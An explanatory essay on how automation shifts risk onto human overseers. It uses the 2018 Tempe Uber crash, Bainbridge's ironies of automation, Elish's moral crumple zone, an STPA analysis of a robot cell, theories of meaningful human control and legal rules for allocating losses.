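# Assigning risk to the human overseers of automated vehicles, factories, power grids and financial systems: feedback and control requirements

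## How automation shifts risk onto the people who oversee it

Safety-critical automation is machinery or software that runs a process in which a failure can kill people, cut off an essential service or destroy large sums of money. Examples include self-driving cars, chemical plant controllers, software that balances a power grid, and programs that place trades or release payments. Most of these systems still have a human overseer, who watches the system, assists it, approves its actions or takes over from it. Job titles vary (safety driver, plant operator, grid dispatcher, risk officer), but the work consists of these four roles.

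A monitor watches for trouble, as a control-room engineer does on a grid whose power stations mostly follow automatic signals. A fallback takes over when the automation can't handle a situation, as in many process plants, where automatic controllers handle normal running and a person steps in when conditions become abnormal. A remote helper advises a machine in difficulty, such as a driverless taxi that has stopped at unfamiliar roadworks. An approver must consent before an action goes ahead, like a bank analyst who releases or blocks a payment that fraud software has flagged. One person often holds two or three of these roles at once.

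The division of work between a road vehicle and its driver is usually described with a scale from SAE International, an engineering standards body, that runs from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (full automation). A Level 2 car can steer and keep its distance, but the driver must watch the road the whole time. At Level 3, the system also watches the road within set conditions, and the person must take control after a handover request, a signal that allows a set time to respond. A Level 4 vehicle doesn't need a person to take over within the conditions its makers designed it for. If something goes wrong, it reaches a safe state by itself through a minimal-risk manoeuvre, such as pulling over. The scale is a poor guide to prototypes, because a company can put an employee at the wheel of a car intended to be Level 4 and require them to watch the road constantly, as at Level 2.

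Risk allocation means deciding who bears the injury, blame or financial loss if a given failure happens. The most obvious risk to an overseer is physical. In 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, hit a semitrailer in Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. Overseers can also be prosecuted. In 2019 a Tesla on Autopilot ran a red light in California and two people died, and prosecutors charged the driver with vehicular manslaughter in 2022, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). They may also lose money or a career, or suffer lasting distress. Rafaela Vasquez, the overseer in the best-documented case, was not injured but suffered all these other harms.

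### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted for self-driving tests struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. This was the first death involving an automated test vehicle. The main account of the crash is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not assign legal fault.

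Uber's software had been driving for 19 minutes, and the car was travelling at about 45 mph. Radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, roughly 350 feet ahead, and the software classified her as a vehicle. Over the next four seconds it repeatedly switched her classification between vehicle, unknown object and bicycle. Each time, it discarded her earlier positions, so it predicted that she would stay still or travel along the neighbouring lane. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and Uber had not designed it to expect people to cross away from a crosswalk. It did not place her fully in the car's path until 1.2 seconds before impact.

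Uber had designed the system to suppress braking for one second in an emergency, while it rechecked the hazard or the overseer took control, because the company worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. The system did not alert the overseer when this second began. Once the second was over, the software would brake hard only if it could avoid the collision entirely without exceeding a preset limit of about 0.71 g (police judged the car capable of 0.92 g on that road). Because it could not, the system sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before impact and started a plan to slow down gradually. Vasquez turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and braked after the impact.

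The Volvo came with collision warning and automatic emergency braking. Uber disabled both whenever its own software was driving, because the Volvo and Uber radars used the same frequencies and the braking system had no way to prioritize commands from both systems. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk across the road. Its emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation came from the manufacturer and assumed ideal sensors, but a British track test with a dummy pushing a bicycle also suggested that the braking would have helped.

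Until the autumn of 2017, a second person had also ridden in the car, logging events on a laptop while the first watched the road. Uber then moved the logging to a dashboard tablet and removed the second person, which let it run more cars. According to Wired's *‘I’m the Operator’* (2022), Robbie Miller, a manager in Uber's self-driving truck division, emailed executives five days before the crash, urging them to put the second person back.

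Vasquez's account was streaming a television show, *The Voice*, on her phone for the entire trip. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34 percent of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, once for 26.5 seconds. Her last downward look began about 6 seconds before impact and lasted about 5 seconds. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to see Herzberg and start responding in time to prevent the crash.

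She told investigators that she had been using the tablet, but the tablet's data contradicted this. Her lawyers later said that she had been reading a work messaging program on a company phone while the show played on her personal phone on the passenger seat. In either account, she was not looking at the road.

| What went wrong | Who controlled it | What Vasquez could do about it that night |
|---|---|---|
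| Software lost track of Herzberg and did not expect jaywalkers | Uber's engineers | Watch for pedestrians herself |
| One-second suppression of braking, with no alert until 0.2 seconds before impact | Uber's engineers | Brake or steer before the system reacted |
| Factory emergency braking switched off | Uber, with Volvo's cooperation | Nothing while the software drove |
| One person in the car instead of two | Uber's managers | Nothing |
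| Supervisors rarely checked the in-car video | Uber's managers | Keep to the rules unchecked |
| Eyes off the road, phone in use | Vasquez | Put the phone away and watch |

She controlled only one of the six rows, but acting on it could have saved Herzberg's life. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road, because of her phone, as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's weak risk assessment, poor oversight of operators and lack of measures against automation complacency, the tendency to check a system less because it has usually been right. They also included Herzberg's crossing away from a crosswalk and Arizona's limited regulation. The NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, called the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" by Uber (Insurance Journal, 2019).

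The probable cause does not seem to contradict the NTSB's own analysis, which stressed how badly people perform when they supervise self-driving cars, although the human-factors site Visual Expert argues that it does. An attentive driver could have stopped, but people in that job predictably lose attention. A reader who sees only the one-sentence cause will learn only that the driver could have stopped.

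Prosecutors declined to charge Uber, and in 2020 they charged only the driver, Vasquez, with negligent homicide. Streetsblog USA's *Human Driver of ‘Driverless’ Car Charged in 2018 Ped Death* (2020) reported safety advocates' objections that the employer, the car's designers and others had escaped charges. In July 2023 Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. By then she had lost her job, along with nearly 300 colleagues whom Uber laid off in Tempe. Wired reports that she lived in motels for months and that a Taco Bell told her to reapply once her legal trouble had passed. Uber settled with Herzberg's family, and its self-driving division received a $1 billion investment a month after prosecutors decided not to charge the company.

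### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a five-page paper on industrial process control, described jobs like Vasquez's 35 years earlier. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, raised two objections to the designer's belief that human operators are unreliable and should be removed. The first was that designers also make errors, which become a major source of operating problems. The second was that designers who try to remove the operator still leave that person the tasks they could not work out how to automate. These tasks are an arbitrary collection, and the operator often has little support for doing them.

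Automation leaves people mostly with monitoring and taking over, and it makes both harder. Manual skill fades without practice, so a once-expert operator who has spent years watching is a beginner again when he has to take control. This tends to happen when something is already wrong, which calls for more skill than usual. He also lacks a feel for the current state of the process. Bainbridge noted that manual operators would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get this feel, whereas someone taking over in an emergency has to act on very little information.

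Vigilance experiments found that people can sustain attention for about half an hour when little happens. Monitoring automation also poses a logical problem. A company installs automatic control because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it is doing the job well. If the computer weighs more factors, faster, than a person can, the person cannot verify its decisions as they happen. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". Her last irony is that the most successful systems, which rarely need help, may require the greatest spending on training.

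She concluded that where a process can fail within a few seconds and without warning, the response must be automatic and reliable. If that is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the process. Uber's design did the opposite in Tempe when, with 1.2 seconds left, it withheld the automatic response, partly to give a person time to act.

*The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* reviewed three fields that depend on technology and found that speed and reliability had improved, but the ironies Bainbridge described remained. People are more than the weak component in these systems, however. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues that the variability of human performance, which engineers try to suppress through procedures and automation, is an asset, and that few of those remedies would work at all without it.

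### The moral crumple zone

Bainbridge explains why overseers fail, and the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish examines who then gets the blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares a person who is blamed for a system they had little control over to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technology at the expense of the nearest human.

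One of her cases is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The operators could not directly measure the water level in the reactor and had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. Believing there was too much water, they shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error. Even the presidential commission, which described systemic problems at the plant, held that without "human failures" the accident would have been a minor incident.

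Her other main case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people aboard. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and a junior pilot with little experience of flying by hand pulled the nose up into a stall. At extreme angles the computer treated its own readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Lowering the nose was the right response, but whenever a pilot did so, the warning started again. American headlines focused on the pilots, although Airbus already knew that the sensors on this model could ice up and had begun to replace them, but not yet on this aircraft.

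Elish traces part of the pattern to aviation rules. US regulation makes the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, and certification standards count an autopilot as working correctly so long as it gives the pilot the specified time to take over. Certification doesn't cover the interaction between pilot and autopilot, so when that interaction fails, only the pilot can be found at fault. Tesla proposed a similar arrangement for cars in 2015, in which drivers would "sign off" on each automated lane change by clicking the turn signal and so take responsibility for a manoeuvre the software had chosen.

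Operators do not always take the blame. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine, the Therac-25, gave several patients massive overdoses, and the lawsuits targeted the manufacturer rather than the technicians. Elish points out that the harm came to light slowly, that the technicians had no means of seeing the fault, and that the machine had plainly not done what its makers intended. After the Uber crash in Tempe, video of the driver looking at her lap emerged within days, and the software reported no fault because it had done what Uber built it to do. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) warn more generally that accidents can happen when every component meets its specification, so safety belongs to the whole system. They criticise current AI practice for leaving operators and users to perceive and control risk.

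The Tempe crash does not fit Elish's idea neatly. Her paper appeared before the NTSB's final report, when Vasquez's phone use was still only suspected. Unlike the Air France pilots, who were trying to save their aircraft, Vasquez was not doing the one thing she had agreed to do. Elish's idea fits the criminal outcome better than the NTSB's investigation, which did not blame Vasquez alone and harshly criticized Uber.

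### Responsibility as a reason to be careful

Many people who know this work would say that the driver should answer for the crash. People have more reason to stay alert if they will be held responsible for a failure than if they expect the company to bear all the consequences. Tiffany Brady, who prosecuted Vasquez, told the judge that Vasquez "had one job and one job only", NHPR reported. Some of Vasquez's fellow operators agreed. Flavio Beltran, whom Uber had dismissed for taking a photograph on the road, told Wired that his lapse was nothing like hers. Elish grants that it is reasonable to hold humans accountable, because machines cannot answer to society in a way that serves justice.

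Uber's records give a rough idea of how well deterrence works. Operators could lose a well-paid job for using a phone at the wheel, and a poster in the garage warned against it. Between April 2017 and February 2018, the company still caught 18 operators doing so, and it retrained nine and dismissed nine. Adam Caplinger, an operator in Pittsburgh, reported himself for taking a picture at a red light on his first day alone. Managers then showed him video of himself typing on the phone after the car had moved off. He did not remember typing. Both he and Beltran said they would not have slipped with a second person in the car.

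This is not a fair test of whether accountability works, because supervisors seldom looked at the video, and a penalty that people do not expect to incur is a weak deterrent. Personal responsibility probably discourages deliberate acts, such as starting to watch a television show. It is much less likely to prevent lapses that the person does not notice, and it cannot give them more time to react when an alert arrives 0.2 seconds before impact.

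### By default or by decision

Uber appears to have assigned risk by default, without anyone deciding that one employee on $20 to $24 an hour should be the last defence against all the faults of an experimental car. Engineers switched off Volvo's braking to avoid interference and delayed Uber's own to avoid false alarms. Managers removed the second crew member so they could run more cars. Each choice made safety depend more on Vasquez's attention. Uber's self-driving division had no safety department or formal safety plan, and its head of operations doubled as safety manager.

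Allocating risk by decision means identifying a possible failure and who will bear its consequences, then checking beforehand that they can. Uber did something closer to this when it resumed testing in December 2018. It put two people in each car, kept Volvo's emergency braking on, removed its own system's one-second suppression of braking, capped the speed at 25 mph and fitted a camera that sounded a chime when the driver looked away for several seconds. The driver still had to watch the road, but there were several other safeguards in case she missed a hazard.

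Any such arrangement should be judged by whether the person knew of the risk and had the time, information, means and protection to bear it. Vasquez had the means, a working wheel and brake, and would have had the time if she had been watching. The system gave her almost no information. Her training had covered jaywalking pedestrians, but the NTSB found that Uber had not adequately recognised the danger of complacency, so it could not have warned her properly about it. Her protection consisted of a lawyer paid for by Uber and a severance package.

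## Finding the duties and dangers a design leaves to people

Someone has to find a risk before anyone can decide whether a person should carry it. Design documents are a poor source for this because they cover what the machine does, and the overseer's job consists mostly of the leftover tasks that Bainbridge described.

One workable way to find the tasks a design leaves to people is to list everything the process needs, in every condition it will meet, and record which software, device or person will handle each item. Designers know normal operation best, and automation does most of the work then. People do a larger share during start-up, setting, cleaning, jams, faults, testing and shift changes. Any item not assigned to anyone or anything will fall to whoever is nearest, and so will any situation the designers assumed would not occur. Uber's designers, for example, made no allowance for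 jaywalkers.

Some of this handover is deliberate. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) tells designers to pass on to the people who will run the system any accident scenario that designers cannot eliminate or adequately control. This is reasonable, provided someone checks that those people can do something about the scenario.

### Accidents as failures of control

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argues that engineers' traditional search for the part that broke fails to explain many modern accidents. *Engineering a Safer World* (Leveson, 2011) treats safety as a control problem, in which an accident happens when nothing keeps the process within safe limits, whether or not a component has failed. When the Mars Polar Lander unfolded its legs, the movement produced false signals in the landing sensors. The software treated these signals as touchdown and shut off the engines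 40 metres up. No part had broken, but the engineers had left this known sensor noise out of the software's requirements.

In a control loop, a controller (a person or a machine) receives feedback, updates its picture of the process and acts on it. Leveson lists four conditions that any controller must meet:

- **Goal:** it has something to achieve or maintain, such as a pressure below a set limit.
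- **Action:** it can change the state of the process.
- **Model:** it has a picture of the process that is good enough to tell what state the process is in and what an action would do.
- **Observability:** it gets feedback from which it can work out that state.

Vasquez had a goal, a brake and a view of the road, but almost no feedback about the software, so she could not have had a correct model of what the car was about to do. The operators at Three Mile Island lacked feedback on the water level. A bank analyst who can block a payment but can't see why the software flagged it has much the same problem.

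A controller can meet all four conditions and still be too slow. Sensors report at intervals, equipment responds late, and the process takes time to change. Leveson points out that these lags limit how much of a disturbance any controller can correct.

### When robots injure people

This account applies well to factory robots. A fence usually keeps people away from a traditional industrial robot while it runs, so whoever goes inside the fence is often there to do something the robot can't.

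*Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) found 41 deaths. In 32 of them, the robot hit or caught the person while moving under its own power. Maintenance was mentioned in 24 of the 41 accident descriptions. Seventeen of those 24 specified the type of work, which in 12 cases was unjamming, cleaning a sensor or troubleshooting. Mentions of maintenance rose from 8 of 19 deaths in 1992–2004 to 16 of 22 in 2005–2017, but some of that rise may come from better records, because the descriptions became much more detailed from 2011.

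*Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* (Lee, Shin and Lim, 2021) classified 369 Korean accidents from 2009 to 2019. Maintenance accounted for 43 percent, installation or preparation for 11 percent, and the remaining 46 percent happened "in operation". The typical jobs in this last group were removing foreign matter without stopping the robot properly, checking products, and dealing with an emergency when the robot suddenly started, so "in operation" did not usually mean normal running.

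These counts don't adjust for how long people spent on each task. Clearing a jam usually takes minutes, so it is probably much more dangerous per hour than its share of accidents suggests.

Less serious injuries are more varied. *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 1,076 claims, about a third of which were for overexertion or falls. The robot was powered in 48.5 percent of cases and unpowered in 18.8 percent; the records were unclear for the rest. The results are not broken down by task. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (Sanders, Sener and Chen, 2024) found 77 accidents in US reports of severe injuries from 2015 to 2022. Stationary robots caused 54 of them, usually resulting in finger amputations and fractures of the head and torso.

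Investigators often trace such accidents to the injured person. Lee and colleagues give unsafe behaviour as the direct cause of 237 of their 369 cases. In July 1984 a hydraulic robot at an American die-casting plant pinned a 34-year-old operator with 15 years' experience against a fixed "safety pole". *Robot-related fatality involving a U.S. manufacturing plant employee* (Sanderson, Collins and McGlothlin, 1986) suggested that his behaviour may have been the major factor, since the company had trained him and told him to stay out. But according to *Occupational Fatality* (MMWR, 1985), a report in the US disease-control agency's weekly bulletin, neither he nor his colleagues seem to have recognised that the back of the robot could crush someone against the pole as it moved. The barrier was also probably less effective against deliberate entry than accidental entry.

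### Working through a robot cell

Leveson's method for finding such dangers in advance, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), has four steps. To illustrate them, suppose a robot arm picks castings off a conveyor and loads them into a press, inside a fence with one gate. A computer, the cell controller, moves the arm whenever a light sensor detects a casting in place. Opening the gate stops the arm. Occasionally a casting jams, and a technician has to go in and pull it out.

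**Losses and hazards.** The analysts first agree on the losses they want to prevent, here death or injury, damaged equipment and lost production. They then name the hazards, which are states of the whole system that would lead to a loss in the worst conditions. The main hazard in this cell is that a person is within reach of machinery that can move. The analysts leave possible causes, such as a careless technician or a failed gate switch, for later because naming them this early would narrow the search. They then restate the hazard as a safety constraint, that the machinery must be unable to move while anyone is within reach. They also need a constraint for when that one fails, for example that something must detect the movement and stop it before it injures anyone.

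Next they draw the control structure, which shows who controls what. The technician can send the cell controller stop, reset and restart commands, and can cut the electricity with a lockable switch outside the fence. The cell controller sends movement commands to the arm, gripper and conveyor, and receives the arm's position, the light sensor's signal and the state of the gate. The technician gets a fault message, a lamp that glows while the arm is moving, and whatever she can see for herself. Above her, a supervisor sets production targets and sees output figures, but not how often people enter the cell.

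The drawing already shows two problems. The cell controller has a signal for an open gate but none for a person inside. The lamp is dark both when the electricity is off and when the arm is waiting for its next casting.

Leveson and Thomas use each controller's duties to work out what feedback it needs. An aircraft crew that must switch off a faulty brake computer has to know when the computer is faulty, so the designers must give the crew a fault indication. The technician's duties determine what feedback the technician needs in the same way.

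The analysts then look for **unsafe control actions** by asking how each command could be dangerous if someone fails to give it, gives it when they shouldn't, gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or keeps it up too long or stops it too soon. Each answer has to include the circumstances, since hardly any command is always unsafe.

| Command | Not given | Given wrongly | Wrong timing or order | Wrong duration |
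|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technician locks off the electricity | She enters while the arm can still move | The gripper drops a casting on a colleague | She reaches in first | She unlocks it with a colleague still inside |
| Technician restarts the cell | Lost production only | Someone is behind the press | Her tools are still in the arm's path | Does not apply to a single button press |
| Cell controller moves the arm | Lost production only | Someone is within reach | The gripper has not closed, and the casting flies off | The arm overruns and hits someone at the fence |
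| Cell controller holds the arm still | The gate opens and the arm carries on | The arm stops with someone pinned under it | The arm stops after someone has stepped in | The hold ends when the gate swings shut behind the technician |

Finally, the analysts work backwards from each unsafe action to its possible causes. The controller may have broken down, followed a bad procedure, received an unsafe command from elsewhere or relied on an incorrect model of the process. The analysts also ask how a correct command could fail to take effect. In this cell, the technician might lock off the electricity while compressed air still drives the gripper.

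Leveson and Thomas analyse lockout, the procedure in which a worker isolates a machine, locks the switch and keeps the key. In their scenarios, even a trained technician can enter without locking off the power because of an ordinary mistake. She may wrongly believe that she has isolated the right component, that a colleague has already done it, or that she has done it herself. They cite a United Auto Workers study that attributed 83 of 414 deaths among the union's members between 1973 and 1995 to inadequate lockout procedures.

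The cell controller can also injure her without malfunctioning. The gate swings shut behind her, and a colleague who cannot see her presses reset. When she pulls the casting free, the next one slides into place, the sensor detects it and the arm moves. Layne describes real deaths of this kind. In one, someone accidentally tripped a light sensor and a robotic platform struck the worker. In another, an automatic forklift restarted and crushed a worker who was removing debris from it.

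The analysts can now check each of the technician's duties against the feedback and controls she has.

| Technician's duty | Feedback she has | Control she has | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide whether to go in | Fault message, view through the fence | Stop button | Nothing |
| Make sure nothing can move | Ambiguous lamp, no air-pressure gauge | Lock for electricity only | **Feedback and control** |
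| Free the casting without triggering the arm, if the power is on | None about the arm's next move | No way to disable the sensor | **Feedback and control** |
| Make sure nobody is inside before restarting | View that the press partly blocks | Restart button | **Feedback** |
| Get clear if the arm moves | Sight and sound of the arm, probably too late | No emergency stop within reach | **Feedback and control** |

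Four of the five duties have a gap. The designers could add a gauge and an air valve that locks, or move the restart button to a spot with a clear view. They could also take a duty away from her, for instance with a floor sensor that blocks any restart while someone is inside. Each change then needs its own analysis. In an example from Leveson, side legs would stop a robot that waterproofs the Space Shuttle's heat tiles from tipping over. The legs create a new hazard, because the robot's base might drive off while they are still out.

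Leveson and Thomas also describe a trial that an MIT master's student ran at an aircraft factory, which was introducing robots and powered vehicles to carry parts to them. The vehicles relied on safety scanners to avoid hitting people, but workers elsewhere in the company had already bypassed such scanners to keep to schedule. The next driver would have had no sign that the scanners were off. The team proposed a warning light or tone, and motors that respond when they push against an obstacle.

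### The written record

The factory team recorded each controller's responsibilities, authority (the commands it could give) and accountability. They used "accountability" to mean what feedback was provided, when and to whom, not who would take the blame. This record is enough for a control analysis, but allocating risk also requires the time available and the name of whoever bears the loss. The fuller record is shown below for one duty from the robot cell, with the Tempe driver's main duty for comparison.

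| Entry | Robot cell | Tempe test car |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | Make sure nobody is inside before restarting | Brake or steer when the software mishandles a hazard |
| Trigger | Someone has cleared the jam and closed the gate | A person in the road; no alert until 0.2 seconds before impact |
| Time available | As long as the check takes, with production stopped | 2 to 4 seconds for an attentive driver |
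| Information | A partly blocked view | The view ahead; almost nothing about the software |
| Control | Restart button | Steering wheel and brake |
| Who bears the loss | The person inside is injured; the technician may be disciplined; the employer's insurer pays | Herzberg died; Vasquez lost her job and was convicted; Uber paid a settlement |

The entry "the insurer pays" needs care because insurance may cover only part of a worker's loss. The Ohio claims covered medical care but only part of lost wages. Their median cost was $532, but six workers with permanent total disability accounted for about half of the $8.3 million total. If the designers can't fill in an entry, or would be embarrassed to show it to the person doing the job, they have more work to do before assigning the duty.

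### How STPA compares with other methods

In failure modes and effects analysis, a long-established alternative, analysts take each component in turn, work out how it could fail and trace the consequences. In the robot cell, this would identify a stuck gate switch or a dead sensor, but would probably miss the accident in which every part works. *Some Challenges in the Design of Human-Automation Interaction for Safety-Critical Systems* (Feary and Roth, 2014) describes a Boeing 737 that crashed near Amsterdam in 2009 after one of its two radar altimeters failed. The crew knew about the fault and had a working spare, but did not realise that the bad readings were still reaching the automatic throttle, which cut the thrust until the aircraft stalled. The throttle display used the same label for this behaviour as for the behaviour they expected.

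Leveson and Thomas say that in every comparison STPA found all the causes that older methods did, found many more, and cost much less. These are the developers' own claims, and finding more causes does not prove that a method prevents more accidents. Leveson gives a more careful comparison, in which engineers from MIT and Japan's space agency analysed a cargo spacecraft. STPA identified everything in the existing fault-tree analysis, plus further causes involving software and human error. The aircraft-factory trial occupied eight staff and a facilitator for three weeks, about 300 hours in all. That is a small expense compared with a death or a late redesign, though it may seem large to a small firm with one robot. Leveson and Thomas give no figure for an older method on the same job.

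The more serious objection is that STPA produces no probabilities. It assumes the worst case and ignores existing safeguards when listing unsafe actions, so a manager with money for two fixes out of ten gets limited help in choosing. Leveson answers that nobody can know the likelihoods early in a design, and that dropping hazards based on a guess would be dangerous. She ranks hazards by severity instead. Her argument is convincing for a new machine, but much less so for a plant that has run the same robots for years and whose staff know how often jams happen.

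Human reliability analysts estimate how likely people are to make particular errors, how bad the results would be, and how likely someone is to recover the situation. Feary and Roth credit probabilistic methods in general with significant gains in safety. They also warn that estimates of human error tend to be optimistic, that data from real operations are scarce, and that analysts often describe working conditions poorly. A figure for how reliably technicians lock off the power means little if the analyst doesn't know that the lamp is ambiguous or that the gate swings shut by itself. It therefore makes sense to run STPA first, then estimate probabilities for the duties it uncovers. Whether a designer may then count a person's response as a safeguard with a numerical value is a separate decision.

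## Deciding whether a person should carry a risk

Once analysts have recorded the duties a design leaves to people, someone has to decide which of them a person should carry. The decision covers who does the task, who answers for it if it goes wrong, and who pays for the damage. Human-factors researchers have written mostly about doing the task, philosophers about answering for it, and lawyers about paying. Their criteria can conflict, often because one concerns who does the task and another concerns who pays.

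### Ability, authority and responsibility

Human-factors researchers working on highly automated cars proposed that a person's responsibility should not exceed their authority, and that their authority should not exceed their ability. *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti et al., 2021) extends this rule to AI systems in general. Authority is what the system and the organisation allow the person to do. Ability includes skill, tools and time, so a car that alerts its driver only at the last second reduces the driver's ability, however skilled the driver is. Control means influencing events by noticing a problem, choosing an action and carrying it out. It requires both ability and authority, but a person can have both without exercising control.

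The technician in the robot cell described earlier is responsible for more than she can control. She must make sure that nothing can move, but she cannot lock off the compressed air, and telling her to be careful does not change that.

People also tend to hold an overseer responsible for not using a control, such as a brake, even if she lacked the time or information to use it. Giving her a control she can rarely use in practice can therefore expose her to more blame without making anyone safer.

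Designers often add that the human must have final authority over the automation. Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, argue that whether this is correct depends on the context, and they use probability theory to support designs in which the machine sometimes takes authority for itself. The clearest case is an emergency that leaves less time than a person needs to react, such as the last 1.2 seconds before the Tempe crash, when final authority was of little use to the driver.

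### Meaningful human control

The term "meaningful human control" comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, where critics feared that nobody could fairly be held responsible for what a weapon did. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) gave the term a philosophical definition with two conditions, tracking and tracing.

Tracking means that the system responds to the human moral reasons that matter in the situation, and would behave differently if those reasons were different. One example of failure is an image classifier that appeared to distinguish wolves from huskies but was detecting snow in the background. It gave good results until someone showed it a husky in the snow. Uber's software had a comparable fault, since a person in the road is a reason to brake whether or not she is at a crosswalk.

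Tracing means that at least one person who designs or uses the system can understand both what it is capable of and that others may legitimately hold them responsible for its effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders will answer for its use, and commanders who accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Nobody in this example satisfies the condition, because the same person has to meet both requirements.

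A person can also be responsible because of an earlier choice. A drunk driver may be incapable of controlling the car when it crashes, but is responsible for having decided to drink. Similar reasoning applies at Tempe to both Vasquez, who had chosen to have a television show playing on her phone, and her employer, Uber, which had made the staffing decision. The responsibility of one does not cancel that of the other. In another of the paper's examples, a pilot should check before a flight whether the collision-avoidance system will let him do what he ought to do. He has to rely on engineers, inspectors and mechanics for much of that check, so if it fails through no fault of his, they may be responsible. The paper concludes that designers must make such checks reasonably easy.

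Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, applies tracing to the same crash. Tracing requires a responsible person with suitable training and a system that makes it technically feasible for them to act on that responsibility, so arbitrarily naming the safety driver or a software engineer would not satisfy it. Kozlovski also finds a gap in the theory, because reasons do not always favour one action. A grid dispatcher who must disconnect one of two similar districts may have good reasons for either choice and no best answer. It is then unclear what the system should track, or what the dispatcher should have to answer for.

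Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues turn the two conditions into four design properties: the ordering of ability, authority and responsibility; explicit moral and technical limits on where the system operates; compatible pictures of what the people and machines can each do; and a traceable link from each machine action to human decisions. They consider these properties necessary but not sufficient, so a designer can use them to reject an assignment but not to prove one acceptable.

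### What an effective overseer needs

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and argue that a person can reduce it only if four conditions hold.

| Condition | What the person needs | How a job can undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | An action that makes a real difference to the system or its effects | The stop button does not work, or the chance to override lasts a split second |
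| Epistemic access | Enough knowledge of the situation to recognise the risk and the action that would reduce it | A warning leaves only seconds to understand it |
| Self-control | The capacity to choose an action and carry it through | The work is so dull that a normal person's mind wanders |
| Fitting intentions | The will to reduce the risk, with due weight for other interests | The person's bonus depends on keeping the plant running |

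On their account, the first three conditions together make a person morally responsible. A company therefore cannot consistently argue both that a job was too dull for any normal person to stay attentive and that the overseer was fully responsible for losing attention. This only partly helps Vasquez. A normal driver's mind would have drifted on that route, but that driver would not necessarily have streamed a television show.

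Sterz and colleagues use the term "pseudo-option" for a control that only seems to have an effect. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports a related experiment, in which participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less causally connected to a drone crash, than those who had one. This is evidence of how overseers see their own role, which a court or an employer may see differently.

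Accountability can also backfire. Sterz and colleagues warn that people who must file a report after every override may let a bad output stand. Workload matters too. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave computer scientists and psychologists 20 minutes to check an AI system's marking of 82 test answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. The study had only four groups, but a bank analyst with a long queue of flagged payments faces a similar problem.

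*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as deliberately assigned, so an organisation has to designate the overseers and train them. The paper warns that a badly designed role can make someone responsible without giving them the agency to prevent harm, which is close to Elish's moral crumple zone.

### Who should bear the loss

A person who can do a task well may still be the wrong person to bear the cost when it fails. *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (Calabresi and Melamed, 1972) sets out the economic approach, which aims to minimize the total cost of accidents and of avoiding them. It places the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply, whom lawyers call the cheapest cost avoider. If nobody knows who that is, the cost should go to the party that could most cheaply correct a mistaken choice by striking a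 bargain that gets the cheaper avoider to act. An employer can pay for a second crew member or better software, whereas an hourly worker can hardly pay her employer to redesign a car. Calabresi and Melamed treat the distribution of wealth and other considerations of justice as separate grounds for a decision.

Construction lawyers have a more practical list. Chambers' *The meaning and contestability of fair risk allocation in commercial contracting* dates it to 1973, when Max Abrahamson, an expert on construction law, published his principles. As White & Case's *Allocation of risk in construction contracts* (2018) sets them out, a party should bear a risk if one or more of these grounds apply:

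- The risk is within its control.
- It can transfer the risk, for example by insurance, and this is the most economical way to deal with it.
- It gets most of the economic benefit of controlling the risk.
- Efficiency, including planning and innovation, favours placing the risk there.
- The loss falls on it in the first instance, and there is no good reason to go to the trouble of moving it.

Nael Bunni, another writer on construction risk, argues that control cannot always decide who should carry a risk, since neither party controls an act of God. According to White & Case, he would also consider who can best foresee the risk, who can best bear it, and who ultimately gains or suffers from it. Both lists were made for firms that can price a risk and refuse a contract, so they need more caution when one party is an employee.

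The criteria can conflict. Suppose a bank's software flags a $400,000 transfer. The analyst can see why, has ten minutes to decide and can hold the payment. The bank's rules require her to phone the customer, which costs about $5 of her time. She skips the call because she wants to go home, and the money goes to a fraudster. If calling customers stops one fraud of this size per 10,000 flagged transfers, the bank spends $50,000 on calls to save $400,000, so the calls are clearly worth making.

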